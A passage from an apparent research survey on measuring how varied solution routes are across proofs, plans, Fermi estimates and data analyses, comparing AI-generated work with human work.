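Goldbach's proof has a higher dependency Jaccard similarity to Euclid's than the finer version of Euclid's proof does, and Furstenberg's scores almost as high as that version. Nikolaou attributes this to the finer version's use of a lemma from a different part of the library. But his figures suggest that this lemma adds very little, since all but a few dozen of the 3,920 items in the finer version's closure are also among the original's 5,435. The finer version's similarity to the original is low mainly because the original depends on about 1,500 items that the finer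 version doesn't need.

Most Mathlib proofs also rely on the same basic facts about numbers, sets and logic. Even proofs of *different* theorems in the study had an average dependency Jaccard similarity of 0.50, compared with 0.58 for proofs of the same theorem. Some of the 0.70 similarity for Furstenberg's proof must come from these shared facts.

Normal-form distance ordered the individual proofs better, but none of the three rewritten proofs had the same normal form as the original, because Lean turns different tactics into different terms. Among the √2 proofs, one that Nikolaou classed as similar scored 0.03 and one he classed as different scored 0.02. The original's normal form has 12,836 nodes, while those of the two proofs have 343 and 152, so both scores mostly reflect the difference in size.

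### Proofs that cite the theorem

One of the proofs in the table cites Mathlib's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Mathlib proves this by Euclid's method, using the smallest prime factor of *n*! + 1, but the citing proof has a dependency Jaccard similarity of only 0.66 to the written-out proof. Nikolaou calls this an extreme form of the difficulty with finer steps, because the argument is inside a lemma that someone else wrote.

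The proof in the last row cites Mathlib's theorem that the sum of the reciprocals of the primes, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 and so on, grows without limit. This couldn't happen if there were finitely many primes. The proof's closure contains 16,247 items, and its similarity to Euclid's proof is the lowest in the table. But Nikolaou traced the dependencies and found that Mathlib's proof of this theorem relies, through a chain of technical lemmas, on the theorem that there are infinitely many primes. The proof in the last row is still valid, because Mathlib had already proved that there are infinitely many primes by Euclid's method, but it isn't an independent proof.

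Two proofs can have a low similarity score even when one depends on the other's conclusion, which matters to anyone using the second proof to check the first. Nikolaou looked for such cases by listing the Mathlib statements that trivially imply each theorem and searching every closure for them. He made the lists by hand, which would be slow for a large collection.

### What tactics show and what they distort

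Tactics can make a proof's plan easier to see. An opening `induction` tactic identifies the method, and a case-split tactic marks where the proof divides into cases. The proof term contains the same information, but it may be hard to find among thousands of automatically generated nodes.

*Nazrin* (2026) points out that Lean's tactics offer many ways to prove the same thing, so two scripts can differ greatly even when the argument is the same. Text similarity can therefore be misleading. Among Nikolaou's proofs of the sum formula, a rewritten version of the original induction proof scored only 0.12 for similarity to the original, while two proofs by different methods scored 0.22 and 0.20.

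Names cause some of these differences. Aryal trained a simple language model on Mathlib's source code and measured how well it predicted AI-written proofs that OpenAI published. Those proofs took 7.00 bits per token to encode, compared with 5.15 for Mathlib text that the model hadn't seen. Names of lemmas, assumptions and definitions accounted for 76% of the gap.

Automation also distorts these comparisons. A tactic such as `linarith` hides its steps from anyone reading the script but adds them to the proof term. In one of Nikolaou's proofs about √2, the related tactic `nlinarith` put its calculations directly into the main term, while in the rewritten version Lean stored them in separate lemmas. The two terms had a similarity of 0.04 before normalisation and 0.82 after it.

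Aryal found a similar effect on a larger scale when he compared the mix of logical steps in OpenAI's proofs with the mix in Mathlib's. The OpenAI proofs were 5.8 times as far from Mathlib as random samples of Mathlib were from the rest of it. When he collapsed the output of automated tactics, the ratio fell to between 3.4 and 3.9. He didn't control for subject in this comparison, so differences in topic may explain some of the remaining gap.

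Writers also differ in how they divide a proof into lemmas. In *Lean Census*, Asher and Pellegrino (2026) counted the intermediate facts stated and proved inside proofs. Four AI-written libraries averaged 0.81 to 3.22 per theorem, while Mathlib and two other libraries under human review averaged 0.21 to 0.64. If a human proof cites a named lemma and an AI proof includes its own proof of the same fact, comparing the lemmas they cite will make the arguments look more different than they are. Proving facts this way may not be specific to AI, since one-off proofs that Mathlib's contributors keep outside the main library average 0.89.

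### How varied AI-written proofs are

The closest evidence on whether models agree comes from informal proofs. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) had three language models re-prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* and compared which earlier results, definitions and postulates each proof cited. The average Jaccard similarity of these citations was about 0.68 between AI runs and 0.37 between AI and human proofs.

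This suggests that the models have similar citation habits, but it is weaker evidence that they take the same route. About 40% of the AI citations were to definitions, common notions and postulates, compared with 13% in the human proofs, so two AI proofs could overlap because both cite the basics, even if their main steps differ. About half of the models' extra citations were to things that the human proof relies on indirectly, so comparing all direct and indirect dependencies would probably reduce the gap between AI and human proofs. It would also help to compare several human authors, since two people writing independently might agree more with each other than with Euclid.

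In *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, Burton (2026) recorded the first tactic of every proof attempt by DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, an older model with 7 billion parameters. The model made up to 64 attempts at each of 244 theorems. The median theorem had two different first tactics, and 49.2% of theorems had only one. Across all theorems, 65.3% of attempts began with one of the same three tactics.

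These figures are weak evidence of how varied correct proofs are, because only 42 of the 13,159 attempts succeeded. The search proved 42 theorems and stopped working on each as soon as it found a proof. Stopping early also left some theorems with few attempts, which makes a single opening more likely. But even if all 42 proved theorems are among the 120 with one opening, 78 of the 202 unproved theorems (39%) also had only one.

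A proof's opening tactic doesn't identify its route. The most common one, `have`, introduces an intermediate claim that could belong to any argument. Two proofs that start with different simplification tactics might also continue in the same way.

Burton also tested the effect of choosing the proof's opening for the model. With 16 ordinary attempts per theorem, the model proved 38 theorems. It proved 55 with a schedule of different openings, but still 38 when the instruction was only reworded. Over three runs, the schedule raised the total by an average of 12.3 theorems. The model could evidently complete proofs from openings it rarely chose, so its repertoire was wider than its default behaviour suggested. The schedule barely changed the total for a newer DeepSeek prover and lowered a third model's average by ten theorems, so the gain may be specific to the first model.

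Burton attributes the narrow range to reinforcement learning, and *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) also warns that such training can reduce the diversity of Lean proofs. Burton's own comparison can't settle this, because the version of the model without reinforcement learning proved no theorems and so had no variety of correct proofs for training to reduce.

### Grouping AI proofs by their dependencies

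No published study appears to have taken many correct Lean proofs of the same theorem from several models and sorted them by argument. Nikolaou's results suggest a way to do it:

1. Compile all the proofs against the same version of Mathlib, and unfold any lemma that a proof introduces only for its own use.
2. Search each closure for the theorem itself or a statement that trivially implies it. Label these citation proofs separately, with the method of the library proof they rely on.
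3. Give less weight to results that nearly every proof uses, and mark those that come only from automated tactics.
4. Calculate the distance between every pair of proofs, and form groups in which every pair is closer than a chosen cut-off.
5. Have people read proofs from each group, and from neighbouring groups, before giving the groups route labels.

The hardest part is choosing the cut-off distance below which two proofs count as the same route. In Nikolaou's small checker, the three versions of Euclid's proof are within 0.25 of one another by dependency Jaccard distance, and every other pair is at least 0.57 apart, so any cut-off between those values gives the three expected groups. In Lean, Goldbach's proof is 0.12 from Euclid's and the finer version of Euclid's is 0.29 away, so any cut-off that groups the finer version with Euclid's proof also groups Goldbach's with it.

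Using only direct lemmas solves this for the primes, where the finer version is 0.31 from the original and the nearest other proof is 0.61 away. It doesn't solve it for √2, where the finer version is 0.62 from the original and a proof by a different descent argument is only 0.39 away. The third step might help by removing some of the common material, but it would need testing on proofs with known routes.

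After grouping the proofs, researchers can calculate route distributions and same-route probabilities as they would for written solutions. Nikolaou also proposes reporting "distinct-proof@*k*", the number of mutually dissimilar correct proofs among *k* attempts. Like Yeo and colleagues' count of correct strategies, this measure reflects both accuracy and variety.

All of this requires a reliable standard for which proofs are the same, but Nikolaou's categories are his own. He has prepared a survey that asks mathematicians to rate 51 pairs of proofs from 1 (the same proof) to 7 (completely different), but it has no ratings yet. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) shows that blind reviews of formal proofs are feasible. Its reviewers compared anonymous formalisations of 30 propositions from the *Elements* with the textbook proofs and judged how faithfully each one followed the text, which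 is close to what Nikolaou wants to ask.

*Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) compared AI and human proofs of five problems by hand, and judged some pairs different and others essentially the same. The proofs in one pair judged different were similar in length, which is another reason not to rely on size. If several mathematicians rated each pair independently, researchers could see where they disagree. For example, if they disagreed about whether Euclid's and Furstenberg's proofs that there are infinitely many primes are different, that pair would be a poor test of any cut-off for counting proofs as different.

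## Plans that reach the same goal by different actions

Solving a planning problem means finding a list of actions that turns one situation into another, and many planning problems have several valid solutions. Researchers in automated planning sometimes want a set of distinct plans, for example to show a security analyst several ways an intruder might attack a network. They therefore had ways to measure the difference between two plans long before language models started writing them.

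A classical planning task consists of facts, actions, a starting state and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it, and effects, which are facts it makes true or false. Take three unlit candles in a row, with the goal of having all three lit. The facts are whether each candle is lit or unlit. There are five actions: lighting candle 1, 2 or 3 with a match, lighting candle 2 from candle 1, and lighting candle 3 from candle 2. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. Here are three valid plans:

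- **Matches:** light 1, 2 and 3 in that order, each with a match.
- **Matches reversed:** light 3, 2 and 1 in that order, each with a match.
- **Passed flame:** light 1 with a match, 2 from 1, and 3 from 2.

Most people would probably say that the first two plans follow the same route and the third follows a different one.

### Distances by actions, causal links and states

Srivastava, Nguyen and colleagues (2007), in *Domain Independent Approaches for Finding Diverse Plans*, proposed comparing plans by their actions, their causal links or the states they pass through. The action distance is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity that Nikolaou used for proofs, applied here to actions. With *A*(*p*) and *A*(*q*) as the sets of actions in plans *p* and *q*, it is

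$$\delta_A(p,q)=1-\frac{|A(p)\cap A(q)|}{|A(p)\cup A(q)|}.$$

A causal link records that one action produces a fact that a later action or the goal requires. The causal-link distance *δ*<sub>C</sub> uses the same formula, with the set of links *C*(*p*) in place of *A*(*p*).

Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011), in *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, give an example in which one plan uses the actions {*a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃} and another uses {*a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₄}. The plans share two of the four actions, so

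$$\delta_A=1-\frac{2}{4}=0.5.$$

The goal is to make the facts *r*₃ and *r*₄ true. In the first plan, *a*₂ supplies *r*₃ to *a*₃, which supplies *r*₄ to the goal. In the second, *a*₁ supplies *r*₁ to *a*₄, which supplies *r*₄ to the goal. Each plan therefore has two links that the other lacks. They have three more in common, which makes seven in all, so

$$\delta_C=1-\frac{3}{7}=\frac{4}{7}\approx 0.57.$$

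The causal-link distance is slightly larger because *a*₃ and *a*₄ also depend on different earlier actions.

The state distance compares two plans step by step. If the longer plan passes through states *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ and the shorter through *s*′₁, …, *s*′ₖ′, it is

$$\delta_S(p,q)=\frac1k\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k'}\left(1-\frac{|s_i\cap s'_i|}{|s_i\cup s'_i|}\right)+k-k'\right].$$

Each step without a counterpart in the other plan adds 1 to the sum. Nguyen and colleagues also give a version in which the shorter plan's final state is repeated until the longer plan ends. For one pair of plans with no actions in common, the first version gives 13/18, or 0.72, and the second gives 0.5.

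The distances for the candles are as follows.

| Pair of plans | Actions | Causal links | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches and matches reversed | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Matches and passed flame | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0 |

Reversing the order changes the states. After one step, only candle 1 is lit in one plan and only candle 3 in the other. Of the five facts that hold in at least one of these states, only "candle 2 is unlit" holds in both, so the states are 0.8 apart. They are also 0.8 apart after the second step and identical after the third, so the average distance is 0.53. When the flame is passed, the candles light in the same order as in the first plan, so the states match after every step.

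The state distance therefore distinguishes the two plans that share a route but not the two that take different routes. The candle example is a concrete version of an abstract one by Srivastava and colleagues, except that in their example the independent actions happen at the same time instead of in reverse order. States are still useful for comparing plans written in different notations, since only the results of each step are needed.

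Published action distances aren't always comparable. In one of their experiments, Srivastava and colleagues divide the number of unshared actions by the sum of the two plans' sizes, which would change the 0.5 in Nguyen and colleagues' example to 2/6, or 0.33. In general, a distance of *d* under the formula above becomes *d*/(2 − *d*) under this one. Pairs of plans rank in the same order under both formulas, but a cut-off chosen for one won't suit the other.

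### Irrelevant steps and interchangeable objects

Padding a plan with useless steps increases its distance from the original. *Landmark-Based Plan Distance Measures for Diverse Planning* (Bryce, 2014) gives the example of a traveller who goes from place 0 to place 2 through 1a. A second plan takes the same route but adds a detour from 1a to a side location and back. The detour adds two actions to the original two, so the action distance is 0.5. Ten different irrelevant actions would raise it to 10/12, or 0.83, which is more than the distance between using matches and passing the flame.

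Roberts, Howe and Ray (2014), in *Evaluating Diversity In Classical Planning*, proposed a uniqueness measure to deal with padded and reordered plans:

$$u(p,q)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } A(p)\subseteq A(q)\text{ or }A(q)\subseteq A(p),\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This measure gives a score of 0 for the detour and for the reversed matches, and 1 for the passed flame. But adding one irrelevant action to each plan raises the score from 0 to 1 if the two actions are different.

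Uniqueness also counts a change of equipment as a new plan. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2023) compares two 15-step plans for moving crates that are identical except that one uses truck 0 and the other truck 1. Nine steps mention the truck, so the plans share 6 of their 24 distinct actions. Their action distance is 0.75 and their uniqueness score is 1.

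Abdelwahed and colleagues propose comparing when each plan achieves each part of the goal. This measure shows no difference between the two truck plans, but it gives a distance of 0.33 between two other plans that contain the same 15 actions and deliver the crates in a different order. Abdelwahed and colleagues consider those two plans different because someone watching both would see different things happen. Under Yang and colleagues' rule for mathematics, in which the order of computation doesn't matter, they would probably count as one route.

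Bryce's own solution uses landmarks, which are conditions that every valid plan must meet at some point. In his example, any traveller must pass through 1a, 1b, 1c or 1d, and his distance compares which of these each plan uses. The distance is 0 for the detour and 1 for a plan that goes through 1b, and changing the truck doesn't affect it. However, it can miss a real difference if the program that looks for landmarks doesn't find the relevant one. In another of Bryce's examples, two plans reach 1a by different roads and still have a distance of 0.

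### Behaviour spaces

A distance doesn't explain how two plans differ. Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2024), in *Behaviour Planning*, instead have the user choose the features that matter, such as how many rovers a plan uses and in what order they collect samples. Each combination of feature values is called a behaviour, and the grid of all combinations is the behaviour space. If *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ are the features, a plan's behaviour is

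$$b(p)=(f_1(p),\ldots,f_n(p)),$$

and the behaviour count of a set of plans is the number of different values of *b*(*p*) in it.

Ranking sets of plans by the number of behaviours they contain can reverse a ranking based on distances. Abdelwahed and colleagues compare two sets of three plans for the rovers. One set scores higher on action distance (0.81 against 0.55) and state distance (0.47 against 0.29), but it contains two behaviours while the other contains three.

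A same-route probability can be calculated by labelling whether two plans share a behaviour, yes or no, but the result depends on which features define a behaviour. For example, Abdelwahed and colleagues suggest plan length as one feature, and using it would make Bryce's detour a new behaviour.

Some features also describe a plan's outcome rather than its route. In *From Stories to Cities to Games*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2026) generate stories that differ in who marries whom, so the plans reach different endings. Their *Super Mario Land* example is closer to a choice of route, because it separates ways of completing a level by whether Mario kills an enemy or avoids it.

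### From a reasoning trace to a plan

To apply these measures to language models, researchers first have to turn each trace into a list of formal actions. Suppose a trace on the candle problem reads, "Light the first candle with a match and work along the row." This could mean using a match for every candle or lighting each candle from the one before. A translator forced to pick one would be deciding the route itself, so it should be able to answer "unclear". It also shouldn't add missing steps, because that could turn an invalid plan into a valid one.

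Asking the model for formal actions avoids some of this guesswork but can create other problems. In *Scaling LLM Planning* (2025), two code models consistently failed to write plans in the expected format, so the automatic evaluation couldn't score the plans. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested models on PDDL, a standard language for planning tasks. Most could write task descriptions with correct syntax, but they struggled to produce plans. Newer models may do better.

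The next step is to simulate the plan to check that it is valid. Simulation is better than comparing the plan with a single reference, which *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) warns can be too strict. Many everyday tasks have no complete formal description, so a language model may have to judge the plan. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) tells its judges not to mark a plan wrong just because it differs from the reference. To fault its logic, they must find a causal defect, such as a missing prerequisite or circular reasoning. Four judge models agreed with human annotators on whether a plan was correct in 79 to 92% of cases.

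Researchers should then remove redundant steps. In *Scaling LLM Planning*, optimal plans had at most 8 steps, while the models' plans had up to 32, though under 1% exceeded 10. Testing each action separately can miss redundant steps. In Bryce's example, the plan includes a trip to a side location and back. Removing either leg alone makes the plan invalid, but removing both leaves a valid plan. Roberts and colleagues searched for the shortest valid plan that uses only the original plan's actions. This can be as hard as solving the task from scratch, so they stopped each search after two hours.

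Their results show how much padding can affect a comparison. LPG-diffmax, a conventional planner, searches for plans with large action distances. On a set of problems about moving crates, the shortest versions of its plans averaged 53% of the original length, counting only plans for which a shortest version was found.

Researchers can then give interchangeable objects, such as identical trucks, the same label, calculate the distances between plans and group them. Causal links are a reasonable starting point because they ignore the order of independent steps. In the candle task, candles 2 and 3 can each be lit in two ways, so the plans without redundant steps form four groups if every difference in causal links counts. They form three groups if only the number of matches counts, and two if all that matters is whether any candle lights another. As with other kinds of problem, researchers should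 choose the level of detail before they see the results.

### Evidence on language models' plans

No published study appears to have measured how often language models' valid plans follow each of the different routes to the same goal. The survey *Large Language Models for Planning* (2025) describes measures of success, efficiency, optimality and consistency, which assess the quality of a plan rather than the variety in a set of plans.

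Some studies compare models' plans with a reference plan. *Bootstrapping Human-Like Planning via LLMs* (2025), for example, compares models' action sequences with human ones by their actions, order, length and final state. But these comparisons don't show whether two models produce similar plans. If two models' plans each have an action distance of 0.5 from the human plan, they could be identical to each other or have no actions in common.

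Researchers could get a first estimate of how varied models' plans are by sampling several models repeatedly on tasks with at least two clearly different valid plans, then grouping the sampled plans by their causal links. Existing planning benchmarks may already contain suitable tasks, but someone would need to check them, because a short task may have only one valid plan once redundant steps and the order of independent actions are ignored.

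### What is lost without the reasons

A list of actions doesn't show why a model chose them. Suppose two models both send the traveller through 1a, one because it compared the roads and the other because it wrongly concluded that 1b is closed. Their plans are identical and valid, but only the first model's reasoning is sound.

Causal links recover part of a plan's logic by showing what each action makes possible. But researchers calculate them from the definitions of the actions, not from the model's explanation, and Nguyen and colleagues note that one plan can have several valid sets of links. For example, if two earlier steps both unlock a door, a later step could depend on either. The trace may show which one the model used.

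A formal task can also leave out the purpose of an action. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) describes a self-driving car that turns left into a parking space, parks and only then switches on its left indicator. People would find the last step inexplicable, because an indicator is meant to warn other drivers before a turn. If the task has no fact for "other drivers have been warned", the car can reach its goal without indicating at all. Removing redundant steps would then delete the indicator step whether it came before the turn or after parking, and the two plans would look the same.

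Researchers should therefore keep the original trace alongside the formal plan, and record any reasons the model gives for its choice and any alternatives it rejects. They can then compare models' reasons separately from their actions.

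## Fermi estimates with several legitimate decompositions

A Fermi problem asks for a quantity that is hard to look up or measure, such as the number of dump trucks needed to carry away Mount Everest. The solver breaks the quantity into parts that are easier to guess, then combines the guesses. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for making good estimates from very little data.

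In a Fermi estimate, the solution route is the decomposition, meaning the choice of parts and how to combine them. *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (Kalyan, Kumar et al., 2021) gives two decompositions for the dump-truck problem. One divides the volume of Everest by the volume of a truck. The other estimates how many trucks it would take to remove Mount Rainier, then multiplies by the number of Mount Rainiers that would fit inside Everest.

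Since nobody knows the exact answer, a correct solution needs a defensible decomposition and a result within a stated tolerance. Kalyan and colleagues score an estimate *A*′ against a reference answer *A* by

$$\max\left\{0,\;1-\frac13\left|\log_{10}\frac{A'}{A}\right|\right\}.$$

An estimate that is twice the correct value scores 0.90. One that is ten times the correct value scores 0.67, and an error of a factor of 1,000 or more scores 0.

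### Two ways to count hairdressers

Suppose the problem is to estimate the number of hairdressers in a city of one million people. (All the figures here are invented.) A solver can start from demand. If each person has 6 haircuts a year, and a hairdresser does 12 a day for 230 days, or 2,760 a year, the city needs

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000\times 6}{2{,}760}\approx 2{,}170.$$

Another solver can start from supply. With one salon per 1,500 people and 3 staff in each, the city has

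$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}500}\times 3=2{,}000.$$

The two estimates are within 9% of each other, so the second seems to confirm the first. But both use the population figure. If the city really has two million people, both estimates are half what they should be, and they still agree to within 9%. Dividing one by the other shows why. Let *P* be the population, *h* the haircuts per person, *c* the cuts per hairdresser, *r* the residents per salon and *s* the staff per salon:

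$$\frac{Ph/c}{Ps/r}=\frac{hr}{cs}=\frac{6\times 1{,}500}{2{,}760\times 3}\approx 1.09.$$

The population cancels, so agreement between the two routes tests the other four inputs but is not evidence about the population.

Solvers who take the same route can also make independent errors. On a logarithmic scale, each estimate's error is the sum of the errors in its three inputs, with a minus sign for inputs that divide. If the inputs have independent errors of the same typical size, the correlation between two estimates is the share of inputs they have in common.

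| Solvers | Shared inputs | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|
| One uses demand, one uses supply | Population | 0.33 |
| Both use demand | Population | 0.33 |
| Both use demand | Population and haircuts per person | 0.67 |
| Both use demand | None | 0 |

The table leaves out errors in the decomposition itself. The demand route assumes that professionals do every haircut. If a fifth of haircuts take place at home, everyone who uses this route overestimates by 25%, even if they each find their figures independently.

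The two routes also estimate slightly different quantities. A workload of 2,760 cuts a year describes a full-time job, while the supply route counts people, including part-time workers. A Fermi problem used to compare routes should define its target carefully, or a difference in definition will look like an error.

### Comparing structure and inputs separately

Kalyan and colleagues write each solution as a short program, which can easily be drawn as a graph with the question at the top, the operations below it and the inputs at the bottom. For example, one problem asks how many litres of water a school uses each week. The program multiplies 18 litres per student by 516 students to get the school's daily use, then multiplies that by 7 days to get 65,016 litres. It also links each input to a fact that supports it.

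To compare two solutions, researchers can first remove the numbers and check whether the graphs match. They need rules for ignoring trivial differences, such as the order of multiplication, a change of units, or writing 12 × 230 instead of 2,760. They can then calculate the ratio between the two solutions' values for each quantity that appears in both graphs. Recording the source of every input would also help, since two solvers who copy the same figure haven't checked it independently.

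Both comparisons are necessary because different inputs can give the same answer. For example, two models could both take the demand route, one using 6 haircuts a year and 2,760 cuts per hairdresser, and the other using 4 and 1,840. Both would get 2,174, even though the second model's inputs are each a third lower.

Scoring only the final answer to a Fermi estimate can reward a nonsensical decomposition and penalize a valid one, as happened with T5, an early language model. Asked how many people are in the air over Europe at any moment, T5 multiplied 10,000 airborne people by 10 "stations in Europe". This makes no sense, but the result of 100,000 scored 0.98 because it was close to the reference answer of 85,090. To estimate the number of jelly beans in a bucket, T5 correctly divided the bucket's volume by a bean's, but its values were so poor that it got 10 instead of about 5,600 and scored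 almost zero.

### Datasets and results

Kalyan and colleagues collected realFP, a set of 928 real Fermi problems from websites, quizzes and olympiads, and set aside 558 for testing. They also generated 10,000 simpler problems from 12 templates, such as how many of one object fit inside another. On the realFP test questions, T5 scored at most 0.21 when it answered directly and 0.04 when its answer was computed by running a program it had written. Answering 1,000 to every question scored 0.22. These results are now mainly of historical interest.

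*LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues, 2025) tested three newer models on 556 of the same questions. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.50, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 scored between 0.40 and 0.47 depending on the prompt. The paper also reports higher scores on questions about clear, standard concepts, but some of its figures are inconsistent. GPT-4's scores of 0.568 on the standard questions and 0.499 on the rest should average 0.53, not the 0.50 reported for the whole set.

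A much larger study, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), measured how far models share errors. It used 2.5 million answers to 529 realFP questions from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Depending on the model, a single answer was within a factor of about three of the reference on only 12 to 34% of questions.

Fortuna and Bertalanič split each error into a part common to all of a model's answers to that question and a part specific to one answer. For the median model, the common part accounted for a share *ρ* = 0.906 of the variance in errors across questions. The number of independent answers that would be as accurate as an average of *N* answers is then

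$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

Thirty answers from one model are therefore worth about 1.1 independent ones. Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, which makes thirty of them worth about 1.65 independent ones. In practice, averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%.

*Probing LLM World Models* (2025) is more encouraging about averaging. It took the median of 30 sampled answers to 15 questions about objects in containers, which beat both a majority vote and a single answer. When Fortuna and Bertalanič used these questions, one model's error fell by 21.7%, but the median reduction was only 2.1%.

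The shared errors don't show that the models used the same decomposition. Models could use different decompositions with the same wrong input, as in the hairdresser example, or the reference answer could be wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possible mistakes, but removing them made little difference. One of their prompts asked for the number first and the reasoning afterwards, so a model may not have used the decomposition it wrote to produce its answer.

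Three of their experiments are more relevant to the choice of route:

- **Different templates.** They gave each of five models a different template for breaking down the problem. The error of the combined estimate fell by 4.6%, but this was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.
- **Steering.** They altered a small model's internal activations to push pairs of copies towards opposite strategies, such as top-down and bottom-up decomposition. The answers changed, but the error of the combined estimate did not change detectably.
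- **Separate arithmetic.** They had models list the factors and let a program multiply them. The combined estimate became worse by about half an order of magnitude, which suggests that the models' main difficulty was choosing the factors and their values rather than multiplying.

The first two results are weak evidence about varied routes, because a change in a team's error doesn't show whether its members used different decompositions.

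No published study appears to have compared the decompositions that different models choose for the same Fermi problems. realFP would be a reasonable starting point, but it has only one program per question, which Kalyan and colleagues describe as one potential way to approach the solution. Researchers would need to add alternatives and have the models write their solutions as programs whose graphs can be compared.

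### Many analysts, one dataset

Open-ended data analysis also has many defensible routes. Analysts choose how to measure a concept, which records to leave out and which statistical model to fit. When they all use one dataset, any error in the data affects all of them, as an error in the population figure would in the hairdresser example.

In one study, 29 human teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) repeated this task and two others with AI agents, which can write and run code on their own. They used four models and told every agent which quantity to estimate, so that results would not differ just because agents were estimating different quantities.

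Another model checked 4,946 analyses for serious errors in method, and 67% passed. Those that passed still disagreed. In one task, the analyses tested whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely, and the estimates ranged from negative to positive. Bertran and colleagues traced the differences to choices such as the number of control variables and whether to combine data from several elections.

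These choices are hard to list in advance. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 items Bertran and colleagues recovered from the agents' work didn't fit their fixed list of categories. Any measure of agreement based only on such a list would miss differences in those items.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, report figures close to route distributions. They asked 150 Claude agents (100 Sonnet 4.6 and 50 Opus 4.6) to estimate six annual trends in the trading of a large American share fund. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which compares price changes with earlier ones, while every Opus agent used a variance ratio, which compares price variation over different time spans. Two Sonnet agents would therefore use the same kind of measure about 77% of the time and two Opus agents always would, but a Sonnet agent and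 an Opus agent would match at most 13% of the time.

However, all 150 agents estimated the trends by fitting a straight-line regression. If the estimation method defines the route, the same-route probability is 1. In the human study that Gao and Xiao followed, 58% of teams instead calculated relative changes from one period to the next. Gao and Xiao point out that their instructions asked for an average change per year, which may have encouraged the agents to fit a trend.

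The choice of measure can also determine the result. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be right, because dollar volume also depends on the share price. The choice between dollars and shares explained 95% of the variance between agents' estimates, and agents that made the same choice got very similar results.

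Comparisons with human analysts have had mixed results. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, repeated the same human experiment with AI models and found that the models' results were distributed differently from those of the 164 human teams. According to Gao and Xiao, the models in that study also concentrated on a narrow set of methods. Menkveld (2026), in a summary also titled *AI “Errors”*, acknowledges that treating the human results as a gold standard is debatable. They are still a useful baseline because the teams did their work before AI models could have influenced it. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) examined a different collection of studies and found that the range of estimates from repeated AI analyses generally followed the range among human analysts. This result is compatible with the AI models using a narrower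 set of routes, since different methods can produce similar ranges.

Consistent conclusions may also come from something other than the data. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by running a coding agent 100 times on each of 11 real datasets and 100 times on versions with every column shuffled, which removes any real relationship. On a dataset about California schools, the agent's answers leaned towards "yes" on average, but they overlapped too much with its answers on shuffled data to pass the test. The same control would be useful when several models agree, since they might do so without any support from the data.

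Agents can also converge by copying. Gao and Xiao showed their agents the five top-rated reports and asked them to revise their work. Afterward, 87% of the agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. A study of default routes should therefore use only the analyses that agents complete before they see one another's work.

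## Easier routes and remembered solutions as explanations of convergence

Models may take the same route because it is shorter, takes less computation or leaves less room for error than the alternatives. They may also take it because they learned from the same published solution. If the route is easier, unrelated solvers should converge on it too. Models that remember it from a published solution may use it even on problems it doesn't fit.

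### Choosing the better route

Suppose route *i* leads to a correct answer with probability *sᵢ* and costs *cᵢ* tokens on average, including the tokens spent finding it. If a correct answer is worth *V* tokens, the value of the route is

$$u_i=Vs_i-c_i.$$

In an invented example for the tower problem, a model succeeds 85% of the time with matching, using 300 tokens, and 95% of the time with casework, using 800. If a correct answer is worth *V* tokens, casework is better when 0.10*V* is more than 500, which means *V* is more than 5,000. Matching is better if *V* is less than that.

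Psychologists have explained people's choice of strategy in similar terms. In *Emerging Minds* (1996), Robert Siegler described children who know several strategies and gradually shift towards the faster and more accurate ones. In *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (2017), Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths proposed that people learn to predict from a problem's features how well each strategy will work and how long it will take, then choose the one with the best trade-off.

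People don't always choose the best method for a problem. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, cite Siegler's book for the finding that children often overuse a new strategy before they learn when it applies. *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) describes the Einstellung effect, in which people persist with a familiar method after the problem has changed and so miss a better one.

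Two models that each choose the better of two routes 90% of the time will take the same route 82% of the time, even if they have nothing in common except the problem. Five such models would all take the same route 59% of the time. Two models with 90–10 splits in the reinforcement learning example also match 82% of the time.

But seeing two models use the same route 82% of the time is not evidence that they did so because it was easier. Two models that each recalled the same published solution 90% of the time, and used the other route otherwise, would also match 82% of the time.

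The better route can also differ between models, for example if one is good at algebra and the other at geometry. If each model takes its own better route 90% of the time, they choose the same route only 18% of the time, so the ease explanation predicts less convergence between models with different strengths.

### Remembering the published solution

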